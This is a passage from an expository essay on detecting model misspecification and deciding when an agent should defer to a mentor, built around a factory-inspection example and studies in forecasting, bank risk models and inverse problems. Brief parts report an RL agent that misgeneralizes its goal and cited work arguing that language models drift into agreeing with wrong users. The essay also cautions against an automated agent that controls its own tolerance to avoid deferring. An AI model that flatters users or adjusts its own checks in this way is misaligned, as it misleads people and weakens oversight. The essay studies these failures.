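The other alarm compared forms on held-out data. Every six months, Katz refitted the current form and its rivals to the first 24 of the latest 36 monthly observations and measured their errors on the last 12. The alarm went off if the best rival beat the current form by a wide margin. He then tried two ways of choosing the replacement. One was to adopt the form that had the smallest error on the 12 held-out months. The other was to choose by AICc, a standard criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters, using all 36 months.

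The table shows how each policy changed the average error on the 38,134 series long enough for every forecast length. Negative values are improvements. The table compares the held-out alarm with a search every eight months, and the tracking signal with a search every four months.

| Months ahead | Held-out alarm, held-out winner | Held-out alarm, AICc | Tracking signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.0010 | −0.0010 | 0.0000 |
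| 6 | −0.0030 | −0.0018 | +0.0001 |
| 9 | −0.0042 | −0.0018 | +0.0004 |
| 12 | −0.0036 | −0.0016 | +0.0003 |
| 18 | −0.0043 | −0.0017 | +0.0006 |

The largest improvement is about 0.4% of the average error at 18 months. At three months, responding to the same alarm made forecasts worse with one replacement method and better with the other. Like an inspector who misses faults, a poor replacement reduces the loss avoided, so the company needs stronger evidence before it acts.

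With AICc, the held-out alarm was about as accurate with five searches as the fixed schedule was with nine. But comparing the rivals took roughly as much computing time as the policy saved by searching less. The alarm is therefore most useful where changes are hard to make for other reasons, for example because staff have to approve each one.

Evidence from the fitting data was a poor guide to action. In simulations where Katz kept the form fixed while the series changed, how badly the form fitted compared with its rivals had an average correlation of only 0.03 with later forecast error. The comparison on held-out data had an average correlation of 0.34.

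The best response also depended on what had gone wrong. After a permanent jump in the level of a series, monthly searching did best and the alarm reacted too slowly. When the data contained outliers, the alarm did better than its matching schedule, because a search on contaminated data tends to select a bad form. The alarm also did better than the schedule when changes came at irregular intervals, but worse when the intervals were regular.

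Katz chose the thresholds on the same data he used for the tests, and he regards the ranking of policies as exploratory. He adds that the held-out comparison predicts the current model's future loss, not the benefit of replacing it. To measure that benefit, he suggests forecasting with both the old and new models after each alarm.

### An agent that defers when its mentor might do better

Katz's rule requires an estimate of q. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that decides when to defer from its beliefs about the world and its mentor. It has a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards for any course of action, and a list of models of how the mentor behaves. It updates the probabilities of both by Bayes' rule. Rewards and values lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

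1. It takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value X of following that mentor in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2, and defers if X > Y + Z or if Y = 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

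The agent is more likely to defer the more the mentor might gain over the agent's own cautious plan. For example, if the cautious plan's value Y is 0.5 and the value X that the mentor might achieve is 0.7, the agent defers with probability 0.1. If X is 0.4 instead, the agent acts alone.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The event can be one nobody thought to specify, provided recognising it takes no more computation than the world-models allow.

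To see why, take any such event E and imagine a world-model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no data can distinguish this model from the truth, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value c. If β is close enough to 1, the agent's set will probably always include this model. Any plan that causes E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defers. The probability that it never causes E first is at least

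1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the initial probability of the true environment. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 if β is 0.9999. If β is 0.95, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The mentor can still cause E, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor.

The proofs rely on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If the true environment is missing, w is zero and the bound no longer applies. The mentor's true policy must also be among the agent's hypotheses about the mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that realizability would be a harmless assumption if the agent considered every computable environment, but they present no practical algorithm for such an agent. An agent that can run on a real computer must consider far fewer environments, and may well leave out the true one.

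Suppose the inspection agent considers only two fault rates for B, 0.005 and 0.018, and the true rate is 0.023. As records accumulate, the agent becomes certain that the rate is 0.018, the closer of the two. At that rate, shipping is better than inspecting, so a mentor who inspects B appears to do worse than the agent. X is therefore lower than Y, and the agent keeps shipping instead of deferring, at a regret of 0.30 per unit.

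A fit test would reject the rate of 0.018 in a long record, but it would also reject the harmless error in A. Cohen and Hutter's rule ignores disagreements between world-models that don't affect reward, and the agent defers less often as it learns. But the rule compares values only within the agent's own list of world-models, so it can't reveal an error that they all share. An agent with a limited list also needs a check against recorded losses, such as the test of the fault rate against 0.02.

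The guarantees about performance and deferring hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach that limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that general bounds on regret are impossible because some environments contain traps that no agent can recover from.

Later work bases deference on familiarity. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks a mentor unless its situation is close to one in which it has already asked a relevant question. The aim is for the agent's total shortfall against the mentor to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The method depends heavily on how the designer measures closeness, because a situation can be new in ways that don't affect the decision.

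*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can abstain but has no mentor. If the agent always begins by exploring, its expected regret can be infinite in the worst case. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn when acting would be beneficial. Plaut gives an algorithm that bounds regret under more favourable conditions, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is most useful when inputs have few dimensions.

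### Asking for help too late

An agent may not recognise when it needs help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, but the agent had learned to run right and ignored the coin. A mentor agent, trained on the test levels, chose the move whenever the first agent asked for help.

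The researchers first made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which move to choose. They tried five measures of uncertainty, such as a low probability for its most likely move. All five led to better results than no help, but the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin. It usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin.

They then used an anomaly detector, which compared each situation with those seen in training. One version used the game's images and the other used the agent's internal representation of them. Both did better than the measures of uncertainty, though the image version did so only barely.

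When the agent asked for help equally often, however, asking at random worked about as well as using the anomaly detector and clearly better than using the uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests came earlier in the level, so the mentor could guide the agent before it made a mistake. Like Katz's tracking signal, the alarms looked useful until the researchers compared them with a policy that intervened equally often without an alarm. Doing better than an agent that never asks is a weak standard, because help from a more capable mentor is likely to improve results whenever it comes.

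To see how much better the timing of help requests could be, the researchers trained two policies directly on the test levels, which would rarely be possible in a real application. Both did far better than the other methods. The policy given the images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it, mostly near ledges.

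Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably doesn't include the coin, since the agent could succeed in training by running to the right. If so, adjusting the uncertainty threshold would not have made the agent ask for help when it reached the coin. The study covers only one game and one training algorithm. It also doesn't specify how much the mentor's time is worth, so it can't show how often the agent should have asked.

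### Deferring for some cases only

An agent that receives an alarm about group B can defer on B alone. With 10,000 units in each group, inspecting both groups would save 3,000 in B but waste 12,000 in A, leaving the company 9,000 worse off than if the agent had ignored the alarm. Inspecting only B would leave the company 3,000 better off.

The agent may be able to narrow the affected cases further. Suppose half the units in B come from a supplier with a fault rate of 0.030 and half from one with a rate of 0.016, which gives the same average of 0.023. Inspecting only the first supplier's units costs an average of 1.80 per unit of B, compared with 2 for inspecting all units in B.

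Deference can also be temporary. The benchmark *YRC-Bench* (2025) tests agents in environments that differ from those they trained in. The agents can hand control to an expert and later ask for it back, so an agent could hand over a difficult stretch of a task and do the rest itself.

### Choosing an action that is robust to misspecification

The agent can also choose an action that would still do reasonably well if its model were wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) derives a rule for this from axioms about preferences. The decision maker has a set of models and fears that none of them is correct. For each action, the rule calculates a penalised worst case like Watson and Holmes's, with the penalty based on the distance to the nearest model in the set. The decision maker then chooses the action with the lowest penalised worst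 case.

With a single model and the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance, the penalised worst case equals

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λL)]

where L is the loss, the expectation is under the model, and a larger λ expresses more fear of misspecification. In the inspection example, the penalised cost of shipping reaches 2, the cost of inspection, at λ = 0.0021 in B and at λ = 0.0237 in A. With any λ between these values, the agent would ship A and inspect B, which is right for both groups, without an alarm or a mentor.

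But the agent must choose λ before it knows how wrong the model is. If the model's rate of 0.018 were correct, inspecting B would waste 0.20 per unit. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, acknowledge that researchers may find it hard to say how averse they are to misspecification. In a simple setting with one unknown parameter, they find that simple rules can adapt to different degrees of aversion nearly as well as much more flexible ones.

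Their criterion also lets a researcher trust some features of a model, such as certain averages, and distrust the rest. If the researcher doesn't single out any features and measures loss by squared error, the usual maximum likelihood estimate remains optimal in large samples, so concern about misspecification doesn't always change the best action.

### Graded penalties for bank risk models

Bank regulators respond to doubtful models in stages. The Basel rules, an international standard for bank capital, let banks use their own models of trading risk if they regularly compare the forecasts with actual results. A day counts as an exception if the bank loses more than the amount that, under its model, losses should exceed on only 1% of days. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions in 250 days.

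The BIS, the organisation of central banks that publishes the standard, gives the following multipliers for 250 daily observations. A higher multiplier requires the bank to hold more capital against the same estimate of risk.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
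| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The standard acknowledges that an accurate model can land in the amber zone, though an inaccurate one is more likely to. If exceptions are independent, the chance of five or more is about 11% for an accurate model and about 56% for a model with twice the proper rate of exceptions. Rejecting models at five exceptions would therefore remove many good ones, but waiting for ten would miss the worse model 97% of the time. The graded multipliers raise the bank's requirement by about 2% on average for the accurate model and about 11% for the worse one.

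Because the record always covers 250 days, tiny errors don't become more likely to cause a penalty the longer a bank uses its model. If the true rate of exceptions were 1.1% instead of 1%, the chance of leaving the green zone would rise only from about 11% to 14%. The disadvantage is that the test never gains the power to detect moderate errors reliably.

Better Regulation, an online library of financial rules, lists this chapter of the standard as effective from 1 January 2023, but each jurisdiction decides when to apply it. The European Union's new market-risk rules were due to apply in full from January 2027. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* reports that the European Commission has postponed this until the end of 2029, though EU governments or the European Parliament could veto the delay. Banks can use a standard formula instead of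 their own models. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that a planned reform is likely to increase the use of internal models only slightly.

The inspection agent could also respond gradually, inspecting a larger share of B as the evidence against its model grows. This has no advantage if the agent wants to minimise expected loss, because the saving is proportional to the number of units inspected. It should inspect all of B when q is above 0.4 and none when q is below. A partial response makes more sense for an agent that wants to limit its maximum regret, since Dominitz and Manski showed that dividing a group between two actions can reduce it.

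## How a check tied to the decision can miss a dangerous error

A check tied to the decision ignores errors that wouldn't change what the agent does, so someone has to judge correctly which errors those are. If they are wrong about the losses or the data, the check can pass a model that an ordinary fit test would have rejected.

### Harms missing from the losses

The inspection agent's limit of 0.02 comes from a cost of 100 per shipped fault. Suppose that cost covers returns and repairs, but one fault in 100 also injures a customer, a harm the company would value at 20,000. The average cost of a fault is then 300, which lowers the break-even rate to 0.0067 and makes inspection the right choice for group A. But the agent still tests against 0.02. With 100,000 records its score is −27.1, and more records only strengthen the evidence for shipping A without inspection.

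Comparing realised losses with predicted ones doesn't reveal the problem, because the agent calculates both from the same incomplete costs. The first sign will probably come from outside the agent's records, for example in an accident report.

Nobody can list every possible harm, but the agent can work out how large an unlisted harm would have to be to change its choice. At a fault rate of 0.008, shipping and inspecting cost the same when a fault costs 2/0.008 = 250. An unlisted harm that averages more than 150 per fault would make inspection the better choice. A mentor who knows what customers do with the units can probably say whether a harm that large is plausible.

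### Using the model for another decision

Even a complete list of losses applies to only one decision. Suppose the company's finance department uses the model's rate for A to set money aside for faults. It would reserve 5,000 for 10,000 units, but the faults would cost 8,000. The tolerance for shipping A allows a true rate of up to 0.02, at which the faults would cost 20,000. The reserve could therefore be too small by a factor of four without the check raising an alarm.

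*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists excluded some models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

This requires someone who knows both the model and the new purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from software analysis of microbes to argue that when some people produce data and others use them, fitness for a purpose can stop being a good standard for judging the data. In the inspection example, the finance department might see only that the model passed its check. It would also need to know which decision the check was for, what losses and tolerance it used, and where to find the records for a new test.

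### A model that judges its own errors

If the agent calculates the regret of its preferred action from its own model, the regret is always zero, because it chose the action with the lowest expected loss under that model. Searching for the worst distribution near the model helps, but tilting, which reweights the model's outcomes, can't add outcomes to which the model gives zero probability. The agent's actions may also determine what data it sees.

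*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with the Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. An action is an equilibrium if it is the best action under the version of the agent's model that is closest, by Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the data that the action would generate. The agent can keep taking such an action indefinitely, even if the model is wrong and another action would be better.

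Suppose the inspection agent learns about faults in shipped units only from customers, who report 78% of the faults in group B. The true fault rate is 0.023, but the reported rate is 0.018, exactly what the model predicts. Each unreported fault still costs 100 in lost business. If the agent ships B, it records a rate below 0.02 and continues to ship. If it inspects B, it finds the true rate and continues to inspect. Both actions are equilibria, but shipping costs 0.30 more per unit.

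None of the tests on the customers' reports would detect this error. With 100,000 reports, the score against the limit of 0.02 is −4.5, so even the clearance rule lets the agent ship. The model would also pass a fit test, because the reported rate matches the model's.

The agent can detect the error by inspecting some units at random, whatever its model recommends. About 8,700 inspections would distinguish a rate of 0.023 from one of 0.018, with a 5% chance of mistaking either rate for the other. If the model were right, inspecting these units would cost 1,740 more than shipping them. The agent should analyse the inspections separately from the customers' reports, because the pooled rate would exceed 0.02 only if more than 40% of the records came from inspections.

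Xu and colleagues apply the concept to language models, arguing that a model which can't distinguish approval from accuracy may settle into agreeing with users who are wrong. They report that experiments on six model families match their predictions, but this is weak evidence for their explanation, since other causes could produce the same behaviour. The inspection example doesn't depend on whether they are right about language models.

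### Subgroups hidden by an average

Suppose 5% of the units in group A come from a worn machine with a fault rate of 0.10, and the rest have a rate of about 0.003. A's average fault rate is still 0.008, below the threshold of 0.02, so A passes the test. But shipping a unit from the worn machine costs 10 on average, while inspecting it costs 2. Of 10,000 units of A, 500 come from this machine, and shipping them instead of inspecting them wastes 4,000. That is more than the 3,000 wasted by shipping 10,000 units of B.

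The agent can avoid this loss only if it can tell which units came from the worn machine. If its records include the machine number, it can test each machine separately. Finding a large error in a small subgroup doesn't take much data. Even after a correction for testing 100 subgroups, about 70 units from the worn machine would raise an alarm half the time.

If the records don't include the machine number, the agent can look for indirect signs, such as faults that cluster in certain crates or weeks. The posterior predictive check on crates with six or more faults could detect this clustering even when the average fits perfectly. Clustering doesn't identify the units to inspect, but it gives the company a reason to start recording where they come from.

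### Concentrated errors and limits on the total

An overall measure of error can hide a problem, just as an average can. In 1973, Per Martin-Löf proposed measuring misfit by the share of information lost when a model replaces the data. For a record of 26,306 throws of twelve dice, the loss was only 0.000024. Rasch, in *All Statistical Models are Wrong!*, asked what to conclude if repeated experiments found the deviations in the same places. He warned that even a small total loss could seriously affect some uses of a model, so the analyst may have to find out where the losses lie.

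Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, measured how badly a tolerance on total error can fail. Solving an inverse problem means inferring hidden properties of a system from measurements of its effects. In the paper's simplest case, the hidden property is how easily something such as heat diffuses at each point along a line. The measurements are 501 values of the resulting quantity, with added noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01.

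The fitted model assumes that the hidden property follows a curve from a certain smooth family. Kazlauskaite made this assumption wrong by mixing a localised bump into the true curve. She then compared two checks on the residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the model's predictions.

The first check, based on Morozov's discrepancy principle, raises an alarm if the root mean square of the residuals exceeds 1.5σ. The second tests the residuals for patterns, using 156 candidate errors made from 13 wave-like and polynomial shapes at 12 signed sizes each. For each candidate, it calculates how many times more probable the residuals are with that error than with noise alone, then averages these ratios. If the residuals are pure noise, the average has an expected value of 1 at every step, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The check raises an alarm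 at 20, so the analyst can look at it after every measurement and the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

With a bump of 5% in the mixture, the pattern check detected the error in all 100 runs and the check on total size in none. The size check missed it because the model's error, with a root mean square of 0.0047, raised the root mean square of the residuals from 0.010 to only √(0.010² + 0.0047²) = 0.011, below the alarm limit of 0.015. Any error below √(1.5² − 1) = 1.12 times the noise leaves the residuals under this limit on average, however many measurements there are.

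When the true curve was a straight line, the check on total size missed the resulting error in every run even though the error was diffuse, so concentration was not the only reason the check missed errors. The table shows how wrong the predictions were in two cases where this check accepted the model in all 200 runs.

| Prediction | Error with a 10% bump | Error with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
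| Value near the right-hand end | 12.0% | 15.3% |
| Average over the last fifth of the line | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Flow out of the right-hand end | 2.6% | 3.9% |

If a user can tolerate a 5% error, the same fitted model is good enough for predicting the flow but not for the other two predictions. The experiments don't include a decision or its losses, so they can't show which of these errors would do harm.

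Kazlauskaite found the same weakness in a simulated ice stream. The fitted model matched the surface speed to within about 1.4% at most interior points, and the check on total size flagged a problem in only 1% of runs. Yet the model overestimated ice flow at the end of the stream by 36%.

These results are stronger evidence against this particular tolerance than against tolerances in general. Morozov's principle was not designed for checking models, and the factor of 1.5 was chosen for convenience. In both cases in the table, an ordinary chi-squared test on all 501 measurements always detected the error. The pattern check also depends on having the right patterns. In the ice-stream problem, the largest remaining error was a wave at the fifth frequency. With a set of patterns that stopped at the third frequency, the check detected the error in only 25% of runs, versus 100% with the standard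 set.

The pattern check also does not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. Its smallest shapes have an amplitude of half the noise level, and it builds up no lasting evidence for an error of the same form that is smaller than about a quarter of the noise level. A larger error of that form will eventually cause an alarm even if it is harmless. The cut-off depends on the noise and the chosen amplitudes, not on the losses. An agent that needs one prediction should set a tolerance for that prediction and collect data that test it directly. It can use the pattern check to look for problems elsewhere.

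### Disasters missing from the data

Suppose a shipped fault costs 1,000,000 and inspection still costs 2. The break-even rate is 2/1,000,000 = 0.000002, or one fault in 500,000 units. If the fault rate is *p* and faults are independent, the probability of finding no faults among *n* units is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the agent needs a fault-free record so long that this probability is at most 5%:

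(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p

The approximation works because log(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small, and log(0.05) is about −3.0. With p = 0.000002, the agent needs about 1.5 million fault-free units. A single fault raises the requirement to about 2.4 million. Even if the true rate were half the break-even rate, the chance of finding no fault in the first 1.5 million units would be 22%.

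A shorter record can look reassuring even when the danger is great. At five times the break-even rate, the average loss from shipping a unit is 10, but 100,000 units would contain no faults 37% of the time. The realised loss would then be zero, better than any model predicts. The clearance rule at least treats the model as unproven by default, so the agent would keep inspecting until the record was long enough.

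The agent could collect the record by inspecting 1.5 million units, which costs 3 million. If it instead shipped them and waited for failures, there would be three disasters on average if the rate were at the break-even point.

The agent may be able to learn faster from less serious events. Suppose engineers have found that one cracked unit in 1,000 fails disastrously. The break-even rate for cracks is then 0.002, and about 1,500 units without a crack are enough to show that the rate is lower. But this relies on the engineers' figure. If one cracked unit in 100 actually fails disastrously, the agent needs about 15,000 units without a crack. It also learns nothing about disasters that start without a crack.

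The calculation depends heavily on units failing independently. If a fault always spoils a whole crate of 250 units, each crate provides only one independent observation. The agent would then need 1.5 million fault-free crates, or about 375 million units.

### Whether the statistical assumptions come first

Spanos and Mayo (2015), in *Error statistical modeling and inference*, base a general objection on this dependence on assumptions. They distinguish a substantive model, which describes how some part of the world works, from a statistical model, which consists of the probability assumptions an analyst makes when using the data, such as that observations are independent and that their distribution doesn't change over time. In their view, the saying that all models are wrong confuses the two. A substantive model can simplify and still be useful, but if the statistical assumptions fail, the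 stated error rates of any test may be far from the real ones. They conclude that analysts should check those assumptions before asking the question that interests them.

They support this with a simulation in which the analyst fits a straight line to data with a trend over time that the model omits. With 100 observations, a test that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so 97.3% of the time. *Statistical Model Validation* (Spanos, 2023) reports a similar simulation in which the false rejection rate rose from 77% with 50 observations to 97% with 100, so more data made the test worse. The line also seemed to fit extremely well, accounting for 99.5% of the variation with 100 observations.

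Spanos and Mayo give a real example from finance. The capital asset pricing model implies that a share's expected return above the risk-free rate is proportional to that of the whole market. A textbook includes a test of this on 64 monthly returns of Exxon-Mobil, which checked whether a constant in the equation was zero. The p-value was 0.40, and the textbook presents the result as support for the theory. Spanos and Mayo tested the assumptions behind that p-value and found departures from normality (p = 0.002), independence (p = 0.048) and stability over time (p below 0.001). These departures remove much of the support that the first test seemed to give, though they don't prove the theory wrong.

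The objection also applies to the inspection agent, because its test against the 0.02 limit assumes that faults are independent and occur at a constant rate. If faults cluster as they do in the crates, the variance is twice what the model implies, and the chance of a false alarm when the true fault rate is exactly 0.02 is about 12% instead of 5%.

A fault rate that changes over time can do more harm. Suppose the fault rate in B was 0.014 in the older half of the records and is 0.024 in the newer half. The average is 0.019, and with 100,000 records the score is −2.3. The clearance rule would let the agent ship B, although shipping each new unit costs 2.40 and inspecting it costs 2.

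The pattern check in Kazlauskaite's study has a similar weakness, because the noise level must be known. When she assumed 80% of the true noise, the false alarm rate was 23.5%, and when she assumed half, it was 94.5%. When she assumed twice the true noise, there were no false alarms, but the check needed about five times as many measurements to detect a real error.

The usual reply is that statistical assumptions, like the rest of the model, need only be adequate for their purpose. Mayo (2018) makes a good part of this argument herself in *Tour IV More Auditing*, where she writes that no useful model is true, and that a model is adequate for a problem if people can use it to find true or approximately true solutions.

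She gives an example from pest control. The statistician Jerzy Neyman tried to describe the number of larvae in plots of a field with a Poisson distribution, but it failed badly. Moths lay eggs in batches and the larvae crawl slowly, so a plot with one larva is likely to have more. Neyman devised a new distribution that allowed for this clustering. He knew it was also false, but it was good enough for his problem.

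The disagreement is therefore mostly about how closely the assumptions must hold. Spanos and Mayo want a test's real error rates to be close to the stated ones, and the agent can set a tolerance for the difference. Suppose it accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 7% for a test that should have 5%. By the calculation used for the crates, clustering can then raise the variance by up to 24% before the test exceeds that limit. In the crates the variance is 100% higher, so the agent should estimate the standard error from the differences between crates, which doesn't require independence within them. With such a tolerance, a tiny departure from independence no longer counts against the test merely because the record is long.

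Such a calculation covers only the departures someone thought of. Spanos argues that no general result guarantees a test's reliability when observations may depend on each other or change over time in unknown ways. The order he and Mayo recommend therefore makes sense for the few assumptions that a targeted test relies on most. Requiring every assumption of a large model to pass a fit test first would bring back the problem Berkson described.

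Svend Kreiner, who contributed Rasch's remarks for publication, adds a condition for using Rasch's own model, which predicts answers to test questions from a person's ability and each question's difficulty. Kreiner says that people who keep using the model after a statistical test rejects it have to provide evidence that it is adequate for their purpose. They can't dismiss the rejection by saying that enough data will reject any model.

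For the model's rate in A, that evidence would include the score of −27.1 against the limit, the losses behind the limit, and checks for clustering and change over time. In other cases, such evidence may be impossible to provide. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2024) lists obstacles such as too few observations of the real system, models that are hard to understand, and uncertainty about how to measure a model's quality. When the evidence isn't available, Kreiner's condition works like the clearance rule, and the agent should not rely on the model.

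### Tolerances loosened after an alarm

The person who sets the tolerance may gain from fewer deferrals. Suppose a manager's bonus depends on how many units leave the factory without inspection. With 10,000 records, the observed rate of 0.023 in B gives a score of 2.1 and raises an alarm. The manager then proposes that the company accept a regret of 0.1 per unit, which raises the limit to 0.021. The score falls to 1.4 and the alarm disappears. Lowering the estimated cost of a fault from 100 to 96 would also remove the alarm.

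Either change could be reasonable by itself, which makes the problem hard to spot. But if the manager makes the first change after every alarm, the chance of detecting the error in B falls from 68% to 41%. The company would still believe it was testing against a limit of 0.02.

Spanos and Mayo describe the same effect in research. If a company reports one significant clinical trial and omits 19 that were not significant, the stated error rate no longer applies to what the company did. On a related point, Rasch had "no sympathy for relaxing the significance requirement" merely because a large data set had exposed a model's failure. He preferred to admit the failure and then analyse how much damage it would do in the model's intended use.

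Changing a tolerance after an alarm isn't always wrong, because the alarm may prompt people to look at the losses properly for the first time. Mayo argues that we fix hypotheses in advance to prevent misleading selection, and that the timing doesn't matter in itself. For tolerances, this suggests asking whether the person would have made the same change if the test had come out the other way. If the company has learned that repairs cost less than it thought, it should also change the limits for groups that raised no alarm.

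The question is easier to answer if the company writes down the losses, the tolerance and the reasons for them before the test. The company can also leave later changes to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result, and apply any new tolerance only to new records. An automated agent should not control its own tolerance if it earns a higher score for finishing work without help.

Someone who doubts an alarm can also ask for more data instead of a looser limit. Most tests require a correction for repeated looks at the data, but Kazlauskaite's pattern check lets the analyst continue after any result and multiply the new evidence by the old, as long as the analyst fixes the model and the rules for the next step before the new data arrive.

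### Omnibus tests as prompts for investigation

An omnibus test can detect problems that nobody linked to the decision, but it flags too many harmless errors for the agent to defer whenever it flags one. The agent can instead take the smaller step of asking someone to investigate the misfit, while still using the targeted check to decide when to defer.

Mayo describes a case in which this changed the conclusion completely. Spanos had fitted a line relating the US population from 1955 to 1989 to a secret variable, and it accounted for 99.5% of the variation. A runs test, which counts how often a series switches between rising and falling, found 18 runs in the residuals, although about 23 would be expected if they were random. The shortfall showed that something was wrong with the model but didn't identify the problem.

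Plots then showed that both series rose steadily over time and that each value depended on earlier ones. Once the model allowed for this, the secret variable, which was the number of pairs of shoes Spanos's grandmother owned, added nothing to the prediction (p = 0.82).

The case also shows why an investigator shouldn't repair a model as soon as a test rejects it. A standard test would have pointed to one form of dependence between successive errors, and many analysts would have added it to the model, but the population would still have seemed to depend on the shoes. Kazlauskaite found something similar when she corrected her fitted models with the patterns that had the most evidence. For the bump, using the top three patterns increased the error near the right-hand end from 12.0% to 16.9%, while using the top five reduced it to 4.6%. An investigator should therefore test any repair on records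 that weren't used to suggest it, because reusing the same data makes the check too lenient.

Spanos considers a missed fault more serious than a false alarm when testing assumptions, because an analyst can still correct a false alarm while revising the model. This is a good argument for sensitive tests when the response to an alarm is to investigate, but a poor one when the response is to defer, since deferring has a downside every time.

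The calculation for group B is the same as for consulting a mentor, but with a lower fee. An investigation that costs 100 and would reliably reveal the true rate is worthwhile if the chance of finding the error is above about 3%, whereas inspecting all 10,000 units straight away is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%.

In a long record, an omnibus test would reject the model every time, and the prompts would become useless. The agent can prevent this by updating the model after each investigation. Once someone confirms that the error in A is harmless, the agent can replace the rate of 0.005 with 0.008, so that the next rejection points to a different error. Other small errors will turn up, as they did when the agent tried to repair its model after every failed test. But each one now requires at most an investigation, and the company can set a budget for investigations and start with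 the largest misfits.

What the agent should do during an investigation depends on how much a fault could cost. At 100 per fault, it can keep shipping A, because a week of unnecessary inspections would probably cost more than a week of undetected errors. If a fault could cost 1,000,000, it should inspect every unit until the investigation is complete.
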